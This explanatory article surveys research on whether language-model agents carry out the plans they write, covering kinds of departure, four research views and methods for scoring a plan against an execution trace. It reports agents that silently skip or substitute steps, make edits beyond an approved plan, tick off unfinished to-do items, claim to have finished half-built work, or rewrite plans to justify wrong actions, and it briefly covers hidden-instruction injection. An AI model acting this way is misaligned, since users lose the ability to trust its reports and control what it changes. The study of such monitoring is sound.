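# Do language-model agents do what their plans say?

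## Plans, traces and the ways they can differ

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as words. The model can open a file, run a command or search the web, read the result, and choose its next action. In *Deep Agents*, a post for the agent-software company LangChain, Chase (2025) describes the simplest agent as a model that calls tools in a loop, where a tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model trigger.

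Many agents write out a plan before they act. A coding agent asked to fix a bug, for example, may first list five steps, and its user may approve the list before any file changes. The agent's actions may or may not then follow the list. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call it an open question whether agents follow the plans in their instructions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ask the same about plans that agents write for themselves. Both papers concern *plan-to-action fidelity*, the degree to which an agent's recorded actions carry out its stated plan, under a named criterion.

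### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the *scaffold*, supplies the prompt, lists the available tools, runs the tool calls that the model writes, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. This growing text, the *context*, holds the task, the instructions, the model's earlier output and the results of earlier actions, along with any plan written at the start. The *execution trace*, which many papers call a trajectory, is the ordered record of what the agent did and what its environment returned.

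The most common control loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. At step *t*, the agent has the context *c_t* = (*o_1*, *a_1*, …, *a_{t−1}*, *o_t*), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. It draws its next action from a policy π(*a_t* | *c_t*), a probability distribution over actions given that context. *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an action drawn from *L*, and its only effect is to extend the context, so *c_{t+1}* is *c_t* followed by the thought. It changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation.

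In this scheme, a plan is a kind of thought. Yao and colleagues list making an action plan among the uses of thoughts, along with tracking progress and adjusting the plan when something goes wrong. The agent therefore samples the sentence "next I will run the tests" and the action of running them separately from its policy. Writing the sentence may make the action much more likely, but nothing in the loop guarantees it. A trace can also contain stretches of actions with no stated purpose. The paper's prompts alternated thoughts and actions for question answering, but for tasks with many actions, the model decided when to write a thought.

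The main alternative is plan-then-execute, which *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes as splitting the work between a planner and an executor. The planner writes the complete plan, perhaps as a numbered list or as structured data that another program can parse. The executor then takes the steps one by one and calls the tools for each. A person or another program may inspect the plan before the executor starts. A ReAct agent can change course after any surprising result, but a plan-then-execute agent in its simplest form keeps following its original plan, which is a weakness if the plan was wrong.

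Plan-then-execute is appealing partly for its security. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, and a ReAct agent that reads the page may obey it. Under plan-then-execute, the plan is written before any outside text arrives, so Del Rosario and colleagues argue that a hidden instruction cannot add an action to it. Their argument is convincing when the executor is ordinary code that loops over the steps. But they also allow the executor to be a small language model, or a full ReAct agent that receives one step of the plan as its goal. In either case, a model again reads outside text and chooses what to do next. How strictly the agent is held to its plan therefore depends on the executor, which the name "plan-then-execute" does not specify.

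Oota and colleagues study a loose version of the design under the name Plan+ReAct. The model writes a plan, and a generic ReAct loop receives it. The plan's structure is then "available as context but is not structurally enforced". (They also built executors that do enforce it.)

### Where the plan appears

The easiest plan to find is a list that the agent writes before its first action. A plain ReAct loop may produce only a sentence or two of intention inside a reasoning passage, and anyone comparing the plan with the actions has to extract it. Other plans are stored in files. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes an "execution plan", a design document that a coding agent can follow to deliver a working feature.

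Some scaffolds give the model a to-do tool. UK AISI's *Deep Agent*, the documentation for an agent from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes one that the model uses to break a task into steps and label each as pending, in progress or completed. The system prompt instructs the model to keep these labels up to date as it works. agcodex's *plan_tool.rs*, source code that appears to derive from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, implements a similar tool. When the model calls it, the function reads the list of steps and their labels, sends the list to the user's screen, and returns "Plan updated" to the model. It does not check what the agent does next. The tool's description tells the model that at most one step can be in progress at a time, but the file contains no code to enforce this limit. In a comment above the function, a programmer wrote that it "doesn't do anything useful" apart from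 giving the model a structured way to record its plan.

Chase makes the same point about the to-do tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, calling it "basically a no-op" whose purpose is to keep the agent on track. Such a tool can still matter a good deal, but it affects the agent only when the model reads the list. When a long session outgrows the context, the scaffold replaces older material with a summary, and Daniel Vaughan's *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, explains that Codex's plan helps the model remember which steps it has finished.

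Written to-do lists may be getting rarer. Anthropic now supplies its task-tracking tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, on the grounds that newer models track multi-step work without a written list. Vaughan reports that a change of 31 August 2026 also turned off Codex's plan tool by default. An agent that keeps no list may work just as well, but observers have less to compare its actions with.

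Finally, the plan may come from the prompt. SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, has a fixed workflow in its system prompt: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues, who use SWE-agent for their experiments, describe such a plan as only advisory. The model reasons from its current context at each step, and they suggest that the plan may lose influence as error messages and file contents accumulate after it.

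SWE-agent's workflow is an *instructed plan*, which the agent gets from its prompt. Oota and colleagues study *self-written plans*, which the agent composes itself. An agent that departs from an instructed plan has failed to follow an instruction or has overridden it, whereas an agent that departs from its own plan may just have learned something after writing it. A self-written plan that a user has read and approved is partly an instruction too.

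### Kinds of departure

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that reads structured text. The agent writes a plan of five steps:

- (a) read the bug report
- (b) write a failing test, that is, a small check that fails for as long as the bug is there
- (c) edit the parser
- (d) run the full test suite
- (e) write a summary

It then reads the report, edits the parser, edits a configuration file, runs one test and writes a summary. During these steps, it writes nothing about a change of plan.

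| Planned step | Action in the trace | Name |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Read the bug report | Reads the report | Match |
| (b) Write a failing test | None | Skipped step |
| (c) Edit the parser | Edits the parser | Match |
| None | Edits a configuration file | Unannounced step |
| (d) Run the full test suite | Runs one test | Silent substitution |
| (e) Write a summary | Writes a summary | Match |

A *skipped step* is a planned step with no matching action in the trace. Liu and colleagues show a real case in which SWE-agent read the code, patched it and submitted the patch without trying to reproduce the bug or validate the fix. The patch did not resolve the issue.

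An *unannounced step* is an action that matches nothing in the plan, such as the configuration edit. Unannounced steps are not always harmful. Liu and colleagues found that SWE-agent, when using GPT-5 mini or Devstral-small, often ran the repository's existing tests, although its instructed plan did not mention this step. They regard this as good practice.

In a *silent substitution*, the agent replaces a planned step with a different action and does not say so. Running one test instead of the full suite counts as a substitution because it seems to serve the same purpose, only less thoroughly. This is a judgement call, and a stricter reader could record two departures, a skipped step (d) and an unannounced test, while a more lenient one might count the single test as partial completion. The configuration edit is similarly ambiguous, since it could belong to step (c) if the parser takes its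 settings from that file. Readers cannot settle such cases from the trace alone, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret unless the criterion behind it is stated.

The example contains no *change of order*, in which the agent carries out the planned steps in a different sequence. It would contain one if the agent had written the failing test after editing the parser. All five steps might still appear in the trace, but the test would be much less useful because the agent would never have seen it fail. In another trace from Liu and colleagues, SWE-agent tried at length to reproduce a bug before looking through the code, and that run also ended without a fix. Many departures from the planned order are harmless, such as reading two unrelated files in the opposite order.

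An *announced revision* is a change of plan that the agent states before acting on it. If the agent had written "the full suite takes forty minutes, so I will run only the parser's own test" and then run that one test, the action would be the same but the substitution would no longer be silent. Admitting in the closing summary that only one test ran would be useful, but it would be disclosure after the fact, not an announced revision. *Initial planning tool*, a change to the Codex code, includes a prompt instructing the model to announce revisions by submitting the revised steps, with an explanation, if the plan needs to change. This is again an instruction in the context, and a model that changes its plan without saying so triggers no error.

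### What fidelity leaves open

An agent can follow a bad plan faithfully. If the bug is in another file, the agent can carry out all five steps perfectly and repair nothing. Oota and colleagues score fidelity and plan quality separately, using a second language model to rate each plan's quality from 0 to 3. On ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 both when a generic ReAct loop received them and when the executor worked through one step at a time and revised the rest after each result. The agent completed 48% of the tasks with the ReAct loop and 64% with the step-by-step executor. Across individual tasks, the correlation between judged quality and success was never stronger than 0.181. That low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek-V4's average scores all fell between 2.53 and 2.84, and a judge that gives nearly every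 plan a high mark cannot distinguish good plans from mediocre ones.

Whether an agent succeeds is also separate from whether it follows its plan. The agent in the example may well have fixed the parser, with or without the tests. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini usually complied slightly more with its instructed plan in the runs where it failed. The difference was not statistically significant, and they attribute it to the model skipping steps on easy bugs. A benchmark that records only whether the bug is gone doesn't show whether the agent followed its plan.

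A match between plan and trace does not show that the agent acted for the reasons it stated, so it does not establish Yao and colleagues' claim that people can inspect an agent's reasoning to understand the "decision basis" of its actions. An agent may run the test suite because its plan lists that step, or because its training has made running tests a habit, and the two traces would look alike. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from SWE-agent's prompt, most runs with Devstral-small still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in that order. Researchers often use "faithfulness" for the question of whether stated reasons are the real ones, but Oota and colleagues use "plan-order faithfulness" for the narrower question of whether the steps came in the declared order.

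### Who relies on the match

Fidelity matters most to people who have only the plan to go on. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent explores the code and drafts a plan for the user to approve before it edits anything. A user who approved the plan in the example agreed to a repair with two safeguards, a test to demonstrate the bug and a full run of the suite to catch damage elsewhere. The agent provided neither, and it made a configuration change that the plan never mentioned. Ordinary permission checks help with only part of this, because they are triggered by kinds of action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in its manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. An attentive user would catch the configuration edit in that mode, but if file edits were approved automatically, it would go through as easily as the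 parser edit. Neither setting would alert the user to the missing test, because the agent requests approval only for actions it tries to take. Someone who reads the plan after the work is done has the same difficulty. A to-do list with every item ticked does little to help, because the model ticks the items itself and can mark "run the full test suite" as completed when the trace shows that it ran one test.

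## Four views of how far a written plan binds an agent

Researchers disagree about how much a written plan controls what an agent does next. Four views recur in work from 2025 and 2026: advice, measurement, adaptation and training. The researchers don't use these labels themselves, and some hold parts of several views.

### The advice view

On the advice view, a plan in the context is only a suggestion, and it binds the agent only if software enforces it. Oota and colleagues defend this view by pointing to how a ReAct loop works. The newest item in the context is usually a tool result, while the plan is older and doesn't reflect what has just happened. The model can therefore respond sensibly to each result and end up far from its plan without any decision to abandon it. On three of their four benchmarks, fewer than half of the traces kept the declared steps in order, with every model tested.

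Their remedy is to build the plan into the program that runs the agent. The model declares which of four kinds of plan it will use, and a simple router that contains no model passes the task to an executor written for that kind. If the plan is a hierarchy of subgoals, for example, the executor assigns them to workers, so the model no longer chooses their order. This doesn't guarantee that the plan is completed, because the model still has to carry out each step the executor selects, and some runs reached their limit on actions before the end of the plan.

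DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, reached a similar position through everyday use of coding agents. A January 2026 post on its blog describes an agent that promises to build both halves of an application, builds one, and claims to have followed its plan. Many users try to prevent this with files of rules or project notes that the agent reads as it works. The post's author objects that an agent can ignore these files too, and that a plan is "not a binding policy". The author argues that agents should propose plans, extract the rules that matter, and then work under a system that enforces those rules.

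Most of the post's remedies, however, are further instructions. The author tells the agent to keep its plan in a separate file and to test and tick off each step before starting the next, and puts the relevant rules at the top of the prompt. By the post's argument, an agent could ignore all of this. Oota and colleagues' executors are a much clearer case of enforcement. The post draws on one person's experience with Cline, a coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gives no counts.

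The advice view combines a claim about design, which holds however capable the model is, with an empirical claim that agents often drift from their plans. The empirical claim could stop being true as models improve.

### The measurement view

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, argues that agents nearly always do what they have just said they will do. Wang distinguishes the step from reasoning to a conclusion, such as "raise" in a poker game, from the step from that conclusion to an action. If the second step fails, the agent says one thing and does another. Wang thinks the real problem is in the first step. When that step fails, the agent announces a decision that its own reasons do not support, and may then carry it out faithfully.

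On this view, much of the reported gap between words and actions comes from how researchers measure it. An agent thinking aloud mentions options it then rejects. Wang's example is "I could call here, but raising is stronger", which names two poker actions. A program that searches this text for the agent's decision may pick the wrong action and record a contradiction that never occurred. When Wang's poker agents had to state their decision on a separate line, measured inconsistency fell from 22–33% to below 2%.

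Wang concludes from this that researchers should ask agents for decisions that a program can read without guessing. Wang also says researchers should look harder at how agents reach those decisions, because an agent that reasons badly and then does what it said will pass a test that compares only its stated decision with its action.

The argument is strongest for single decisions. Wang's agents stated a decision and acted on it in the same response, so nothing could happen in between. A coding agent may write "run the full test suite" in its plan and reach that step a hundred tool results later. The poker study had no such delay, so it gives little reason to think that agents follow long plans equally well.

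### The adaptation view

A plan usually comes before anyone knows what the work will involve. Reproducing a bug before fixing it is sensible when the cause is obscure, but may waste time when the bug report quotes the faulty line. An agent that sees the quoted line and goes straight to the fix has departed from its plan but probably served its user well. Liu and colleagues therefore call strict compliance "neither necessary nor always beneficial". They want researchers and developers to monitor compliance scores rather than try to maximise them.

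They suggest two uses for such a score. While an agent is working, a scaffold could detect harmful departures from the plan, such as a missing phase or a damaging change of order, and then remind the agent of the plan or refine the plan. During training, the score could help teach a model to follow plans that suit the task, provided the model can still adapt them.

The case against maximising compliance is even stronger when agents write their own plans, because an agent can raise its score by changing the plan instead of its behaviour. It could write plans so vague that almost any trace would satisfy them. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to operate phones and computers through the screen, similarly warns that an agent may make its words and actions agree by adapting the plan to justify a wrong action.

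Good judgement and habit can produce the same trace, which is a difficulty for the adaptation view. When Liu and colleagues' prompt put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. They take this as a sign that agents favour a workflow that works over the order in the prompt. But the model may have learned that sequence in training and repeated it, and Liu and colleagues themselves suspect that models overfit to the standard workflow. They also don't defend departures from plans in general, since they found that agents fixed more bugs when given the standard plan.

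### The training view

In *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks many times, and a scoring program rewards only the final result. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely. The plan and the actions share one score, so if an agent plans one thing, does another and succeeds, training reinforces both. If the agent plans well but fails because of a later mistake, training discourages the good plan along with the mistake. The score does not depend on whether the actions followed the plan. The strongest form of the training view is that such training gives a model no incentive to make its plans and actions agree.

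Several groups that train agents have made parts of this argument, and some worry about lucky successes. *RAGEN* (2025) describes a model that solved a level of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, despite incoherent plans along the way, and warns that outcome-based reward alone "may not sufficiently penalize poor reasoning traces". *FrameThinker* (2025), which studies a model that selects frames to inspect in long videos, reports that rewards could reinforce illogical actions that happened to precede a correct answer. It concludes that training needs "a mechanism to enforce consistency between the model's reasoning and its subsequent actions".

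Others worry that good steps in failed attempts go uncredited. Cai and colleagues object that when an agent states a correct plan and then taps the wrong thing, the plan and the tap get the same penalty. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) raises the same objection for longer runs, where an agent that goes wrong only at the last step gets no more credit than one that was wrong throughout. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) states formally that rewarding the final answer amounts to giving every step an equal share of the reward, whether the step was sound or not.

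These warnings are weaker than the claim that a model has "no reason" to follow its plan. If following a plan makes success more likely, training that rewards success will also reinforce following the plan. *WebAnchor* (2026) relies on this effect. It trains an agent's planning first and then rewards the executor only for a correct final answer, which it describes as "encouraging the executor to follow the plan". The stronger claim is therefore most plausible for steps that don't affect the score. For example, a user may care a great deal whether the agent writes a failing test or an honest summary, but a program that checks only whether the bug is gone gives no credit for either.

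### How far the views are compatible

The advice and measurement views mostly concern different pieces of text, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the agent that planned to run the full test suite writes "I will run the parser's test" and then runs only that test. The action matches its latest statement, as Wang would expect, but doesn't carry out the plan, as Oota and colleagues would expect. An agent can keep to every immediate decision and still drift far from a plan it wrote fifty steps earlier. The two views would conflict if reading errors of the kind Wang found also explained most of the departures that Oota and colleagues recorded. The poker results are a reason to check for this, but they cannot establish it.

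The advice and training views are also compatible. The advice view describes what happens while an agent runs, and the training view explains how the model came to behave as it does. If training has done little to make a model follow its plans, outside enforcement becomes more useful. Supporters of the two views disagree about the remedy, since those who hold the advice view would change the executor and those who hold the training view would change the rewards.

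Enforcement and adaptation are harder to reconcile. An executor that holds an agent to a fixed plan prevents good departures as well as bad ones. But enforcement does not require a fixed plan. Oota and colleagues' step-by-step executor lets the agent adapt, provided it changes the plan first. This allows much of the flexibility Liu and colleagues want and leaves a record for the user.

The training and measurement views are harder to reconcile. If rewarding results makes models act differently from what they say, we might expect models trained to reason at length to contradict their own decisions. Wang found no such contradictions in DeepSeek-v4-pro, a reasoning model, although that run contained fewer than a hundred usable decisions. A supporter of the training view could reply that the mismatch arises earlier, between the reasoning and the conclusion, where Wang also finds the fault. Wang's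 experiment did not test this reply because it did not compare models before and after training.

The views are easy to combine. Liu and colleagues, for example, call the instructed plan advisory, defend some departures from it, and warn against training models solely for task success.

### The questions that divide them

Six questions separate the views, or decide how much of each is right.

1. What counts as a departure? Wang compares an action with the decision stated just before it, while Oota and colleagues compare a whole trace with the opening plan. Extra actions matter under some criteria and not others. An unplanned run of the existing tests lowers Liu and colleagues' score, but Oota and colleagues allow extra actions between the planned steps. There is also the matter of clumsiness. If an agent means to tap a button and misses, it has failed to carry out its plan, but hardly in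 the same way as an agent that taps something else on purpose.

2. How common are departures? The measurement view is that agents rarely contradict their immediate decisions. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, report the opposite for agents that operate phones, which often reasoned their way to the correct action and then took a wrong one. They relied on a model to infer the intended action from free text, so Wang's warning about measurement applies to their work too, although they checked that model's judgements against human labels.

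3. Does the plan influence action at all? A matching trace cannot settle this. On the advice view, the plan has some influence but not enough to rely on. The training view leaves room for plans with no influence. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, investigated a similar possibility by cutting a model's reasoning short to see whether its answer would change. Their models were answering puzzles, so the results do not transfer directly to agents that act over many steps.

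4. What does training do? If rewarding results alone causes the problem, a separate reward for consistency might fix it. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, include such a reward in their training. But *Why2Speak* (2026) found that a reward meant to make a model's behaviour depend on its reasoning brought no measurable improvement over a reward for accuracy. Cai and colleagues add that a reward for agreement does not determine whether the plan or the action should change.

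5. Do agents disclose their departures? DAPLab's complaint is partly that the agent built half an application, but also that it claimed to have finished. Supporters of the adaptation view have as much reason to care, because a user cannot judge whether a change was sensible without knowing about it. The compliance measures of Liu and colleagues and of Oota and colleagues do not settle this, as both look for planned steps among the actions and give no credit for announcing a revision.

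6. When is a departure justified? A good result is not enough, since a careless shortcut sometimes works. Cai and colleagues give a clear rule for training: when the plan is right and the action is wrong, correct the action, and when the action is right and the plan is wrong, do not force the action to fit the plan. To apply the rule, they need a reference action for every step, which human-made training data can supply. A user watching an agent at work on a new task has no such answer key, and must judge the departure from what the agent knew at the time and from what the user had agreed to.

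## How to align a plan with an execution trace

A plan is usually prose and a trace is a log of tool calls, so researchers must turn both into the same kind of list before comparing them. A short program can then match the lists. Preparing them takes most of the judgement, and two careful people may do it differently.

### Preparing the two lists

If the agent submitted its plan through a to-do tool, the list already exists. Otherwise someone has to find the plan in the agent's text. Oota and colleagues rate plans with an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score something against a rubric. The judge is instructed to take the first section labelled as a plan. If there is none, it infers the plan from the agent's opening reasoning, and if that fails, it reports that it cannot find a plan. It must not fill in missing steps from the trace, because a plan reconstructed from the agent's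 actions will match them, which could make the comparison circular.

The reader then splits the plan into steps that can be checked. "Run the tests and fix any failures" contains two actions and a condition, while "understand the codebase" contains nothing definite to look for. A useful test is whether the reader can say, before opening the trace, which actions would count as doing the step. Oota and colleagues make the comparison with a rule-based program they call a verifier. Before matching, it removes any text that doesn't describe an action.

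This filtering can determine whether an agent counts as having followed its plan. One of their examples from ALFWorld, the household text game, is a six-step plan for putting two pillows on a sofa. The first and fourth steps are to look around and identify where a pillow is. The agent walked to the sofa and the armchair, took a pillow, carried it to the sofa and went back for the other, with a few extra actions along the way, but it never issued a separate command to look. It skipped two of the six steps if "look around" needs its own action, but did everything in order if "look around" is only a preamble to "go to that location and take the pillow".

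The actions need labels too. In the running example, the agent edits the parser and then a configuration file, probably with the same editing tool. A checker that labels actions by tool name alone would record both as edits, so the second would look like part of the planned work. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, treats each tool call as a typed event tied to the particular things it acts on, and labels like these would distinguish the two edits.

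Labels that are too literal cause the opposite problem. Another ALFWorld plan ends with "put mug in coffeemachine", and the matching action in the trace is "move mug 1 to coffeemachine 1". Oota and colleagues handle such differences with benchmark-specific rules that compare the intent and target of a step with those of an action. On a sensible reading, the agent carried out all six steps of the mug plan in seven actions, including an extra visit to a second countertop.

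Coding agents rarely take just one action for each planned step. An agent may read thirty files to carry out "find the relevant code", and under strict one-to-one matching, twenty-nine of those reads would count as unannounced. The checker therefore has to group actions that serve the same step. The actions in the running example are already grouped, which is why there are five for the five planned steps.

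### Matching steps with actions

Process mining, a field that studies business processes through the logs they leave in computer systems, has a standard method for matching a plan to a trace. In *conformance checking*, practitioners compare a model of how a process should go, such as a loan application, with the log of an actual case to find deviations. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes *alignments* as the current state of the art in the field. An alignment pairs each event in the log with the corresponding step in the model, if there is one. An event without a matching step is a *log move*, which for an agent means a step it took but didn't announce in its plan. A step without a matching event is a *model move*, meaning a planned step that the agent skipped.

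Each kind of move has a penalty, and the best alignment has the lowest total penalty. In the simplest scheme, the penalty is zero for a matched pair and one for a skipped step, an unannounced step or a substitution. This scheme gives the following result for the running example.

| Plan | Trace | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Read the bug report | 0 |
| Write a failing test | (nothing) | 1 |
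| Edit the parser | Edit the parser | 0 |
| (nothing) | Edit a configuration file | 1 |
| Run the full test suite | Run one test | 1 |
| Write a summary | Write a summary | 0 |

The agent departed from its plan three times in total. It did 3 of its 5 planned steps as written, and 3 of its 5 actions were in the plan. If running one test counts as running the suite, there are only two departures and both shares rise to 4 of 5.

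To find the cheapest alignment, a program works through the lists from the beginning. Let *D(i, j)* be the lowest cost of aligning the first *i* steps with the first *j* actions. Then *D(i, 0)* = *i*, *D(0, j)* = *j*, and otherwise

*D(i, j)* = min { *D(i−1, j)* + 1, *D(i, j−1)* + 1, *D(i−1, j−1)* + *s(i, j)* }

The program can skip step *i*, treat action *j* as unannounced, or pair the two. The pairing penalty *s(i, j)* is 0 for a match and 1 for a substitution. For five steps and five actions, the program fills in twenty-five values beyond the starting row and column. With these penalties, the last value is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other.

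An alignment can have the minimum cost and still misdescribe what the agent did. If any action may substitute for any step, the running example has other alignments that also cost three. One of them pairs "write a failing test" with the parser edit, "edit the parser" with the configuration edit, and the full suite with the single test. It has three substitutions and no skipped or unannounced steps, which is plainly wrong. Allowing a substitution only where the action serves the step's purpose rules out such alignments. Only the single test qualifies here, so the alignment in the table becomes the only one with the minimum cost. The algorithm still depends on someone judging which actions serve the same purpose as a step.

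Process mining usually avoids this decision by not allowing substitutions. The full suite would count as a skipped step and the single test as an unannounced one, for a total penalty of four.

### From costs to scores

An alignment cost of four matters more in a five-step plan than in a 200-step plan, so researchers usually scale the cost. Process miners divide it by the cost when nothing matches, then subtract the result from 1 to get *fitness*. In the running example, if nothing matched, there would be five skipped steps and five unannounced ones, so fitness is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. It would be 0.8 if the single test counted as a match for the suite.

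*CostBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that must find cheap sequences of tool calls, divides the Levenshtein distance by the length of the longer sequence. The running example again gives 3/5, or 0.6, but on this scale 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. Subtracting the result from 1, so that higher is better, gives 0.4. *CostBench* compares the trace with a reference sequence of actions rather than the agent's own plan, so an agent could score well while ignoring its plan.

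Unit costs are only one option. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) mentions cost functions that penalise only log moves, and others that treat certain activities as milestones with a very large penalty for omission. A user who worries mainly about what the agent touches might penalise only log moves, which would count the configuration edit and ignore the missing test. A user who approved the plan because it included a failing test might make that step a milestone. With a penalty of 10 for skipping it, the running example's cost would rise from 3 to 12. Both choices are valid, but the resulting scores are not comparable.

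Changes of order are hard to score in any scheme of this kind. Suppose the agent does all five steps but writes the failing test after editing the parser. The alignment records a skipped test in the planned place and an unplanned test later, so it counts two deviations, although the agent neither omitted nor added anything. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) uses an edit distance with a separate operation for moving a step, which counts the same as adding or removing one, so this change would count as one deviation. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025) includes a measure that counts only actions that appear in one of the two sequences but not the other. It would count no deviations here, which would hide a change of order that matters for the bug fix. Both papers compare plans written by language models with reference plans, but their formulas work equally well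 for a plan and a trace.

So far the plan has been a single list, but some plans contain alternatives. Process-mining methods are designed for these too. A process model can permit many sequences, and the alignment finds the permitted sequence closest to the trace. This search can take a great deal of computation for complicated models, but most agents' plans are short enough that this doesn't matter.

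One of Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld plans has two branches for heating a tomato and throwing it away, one for a tomato in the fridge and one for a tomato on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, moved on to the countertop, took the tomato there and heated it. It would be unfair to expect the agent to follow both branches, but which one matches the trace more closely depends on how the actions are labelled. If the label is just "take tomato", the fridge branch is closer, because the agent went to the fridge and opened it, but if the label includes where the tomato was, the countertop branch is closer.

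### Scoring phases instead of steps

Liu and colleagues use coarser units. They sort each of SWE-agent's actions into a phase of work and compare the phases with the instructed plan of navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. Let Φ be the set of planned phases, *m* their number, and *S* the set of phases that occur in the trace. Their score has three parts:

- *Phase compliance* = |Φ ∩ *S*| / *m*, the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
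- *Order compliance* = LIS(*i_1*, …, *i_m*) / *m*, where *i_k* is the position at which phase *k* first occurs. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the most positions one can keep, reading from left to right, so that each is higher than the one before.
- *Phase fidelity* = *m* / |Φ ∪ *S*|, which falls when the trace contains kinds of work outside the plan.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, that is, the cube root of their product.

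They illustrate the formulas with two traces that went wrong. In one, SWE-agent started reproduction before navigation. The plan's four phases, in order, first occur at positions 5, 1, 8 and 10 in the trace. The longest increasing subsequence has three entries (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases are present, and if nothing outside the plan occurs, the overall score is the cube root of 1 × 0.75 × 1, or about 0.91.

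In the other trace, the agent went straight from navigation to patching and submitted the result. Phase compliance is 2/4 = 0.5. The two phases that occur are in the right order, but the formula divides by all four planned phases, so order compliance is also 0.5. Phase fidelity is 1, and the overall score is about 0.63.

A skipped phase therefore lowers both phase compliance and order compliance. If order compliance considered only the phases that occurred, the second trace would score 1 for order and about 0.79 overall. An agent can therefore have a low average for order compliance without doing any phases out of order. Its order compliance can never exceed its phase compliance, so the gap between the two shows how much it did out of order. GPT-5 mini, for example, averaged 0.72 on both in the runs where it fixed the bug, so it skipped phases but almost never swapped them.

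Phase fidelity counts the kinds of work an agent does, regardless of how many actions each involves. An agent that runs the repository's existing tests when the plan doesn't include them scores 4/5 = 0.8, whether it runs them once or fifty times. Its overall score cannot exceed 0.93, even if it carries out the whole plan in order. The penalty is harsh for one useful test run, but lenient if the agent spends most of its effort on something nobody requested.

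Comparing phases does not detect substitutions within a phase. Suppose the running example's five steps become five phases: navigation, reproduction, patching, validation and summary. The configuration edit counts as patching, as does the parser edit, and the single test counts as validation, as the full suite would. The missing reproduction is the only departure left, whereas the alignment found three in the same trace. Phase and order compliance are both 0.8, phase fidelity is 1, and the overall score is about 0.86. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their phases may omit fine-grained actions, but argue that they capture the core stages of the work. That is reasonable for studying how an agent approaches a bug, but less so for a user who agreed to the full test suite and wants to know whether it ran.

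They chose the geometric mean so that a good score in one part would not make up for a bad score in another. It prevents this only when a part is close to zero. For the trace that skipped two phases, an ordinary average would give 0.67 instead of 0.63. For the trace with the wrong order, the two averages differ by less than 0.01.

The formulas improve on a simple alignment by allowing an agent to return to a phase. In Liu and colleagues' example of a compliant run, the agent patched the file, tested the patch, edited the file again to handle unusual cases and tested it again. A simple alignment would record the second round as two unannounced steps. The formulas give the run a perfect score of 1, which is right because good programmers work this way. But they count only the first visit to each phase, so an agent could run one trivial test and get full credit for validation.

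### Requiring every step

Oota and colleagues' verifier either passes or fails a trace. For a plan with checkable steps *s_1*, …, *s_k*, a trace passes only if it contains a match for every step, in the declared order. The agent may take any unannounced steps between those matches without penalty.

The running example fails this rule because there is no failing test. An agent that did nothing would also fail, while an agent that completed all five steps and edited ten unrelated files in between would pass. The rule suits Oota and colleagues' question of whether a plan's structure survives execution, but it would be a poor way to check that an agent did only what its user approved.

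The verifier matches plan steps to actions by dynamic programming, the same kind of calculation as the formula for *D(i, j)*. Suppose the plan is to read a configuration file, edit the parser and run a test, but the agent edits the parser, runs the test and only then reads the file. A program that takes the first match it finds for each step will pair the first step with the last action, leaving no later actions for the other two steps. Dynamic programming leaves the first step unmatched and matches the other two in order. The trace fails either way, but a report of what went wrong would be much more accurate with dynamic programming.

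The verifier also doesn't check whether an action worked. In the pillow trace, the agent tried to "put" the first pillow on the sofa and then immediately to "move" it there, probably because the game had not accepted the first command. Either attempt would look like the planned step. Ignoring whether actions succeed is a sensible way to separate fidelity from competence, since an agent that tries a step and fails has not abandoned its plan. But it also means that a pass is not evidence that the agent completed the steps.

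Some plans have no checkable steps. Oota and colleagues exclude traces with such plans from the pass rate and report them separately, which is better than counting them as passes. But an agent that writes only vague plans will rarely be tested, so the number of exclusions is as important as the pass rate.

### How step size changes the score

The same behaviour can produce very different scores depending on how finely the plan divides the work. Suppose the project's full test suite has four files and the agent ran one. Here are three ways to write the plan from the running example.

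| Version of the plan | Steps found in the trace | Every step required |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the bug; fix the parser; check the fix and report | 3 of 3 | Pass |
| The original five steps | 3 of 5 | Fail |
| The original steps, with each of the four test files as a separate step | 4 of 8 | Fail |

The agent's actions are identical in all three rows. Comparing them with the coarsest plan reveals none of the departures. Under the finest plan, the agent gets credit for the one test file but is penalised for the other three.

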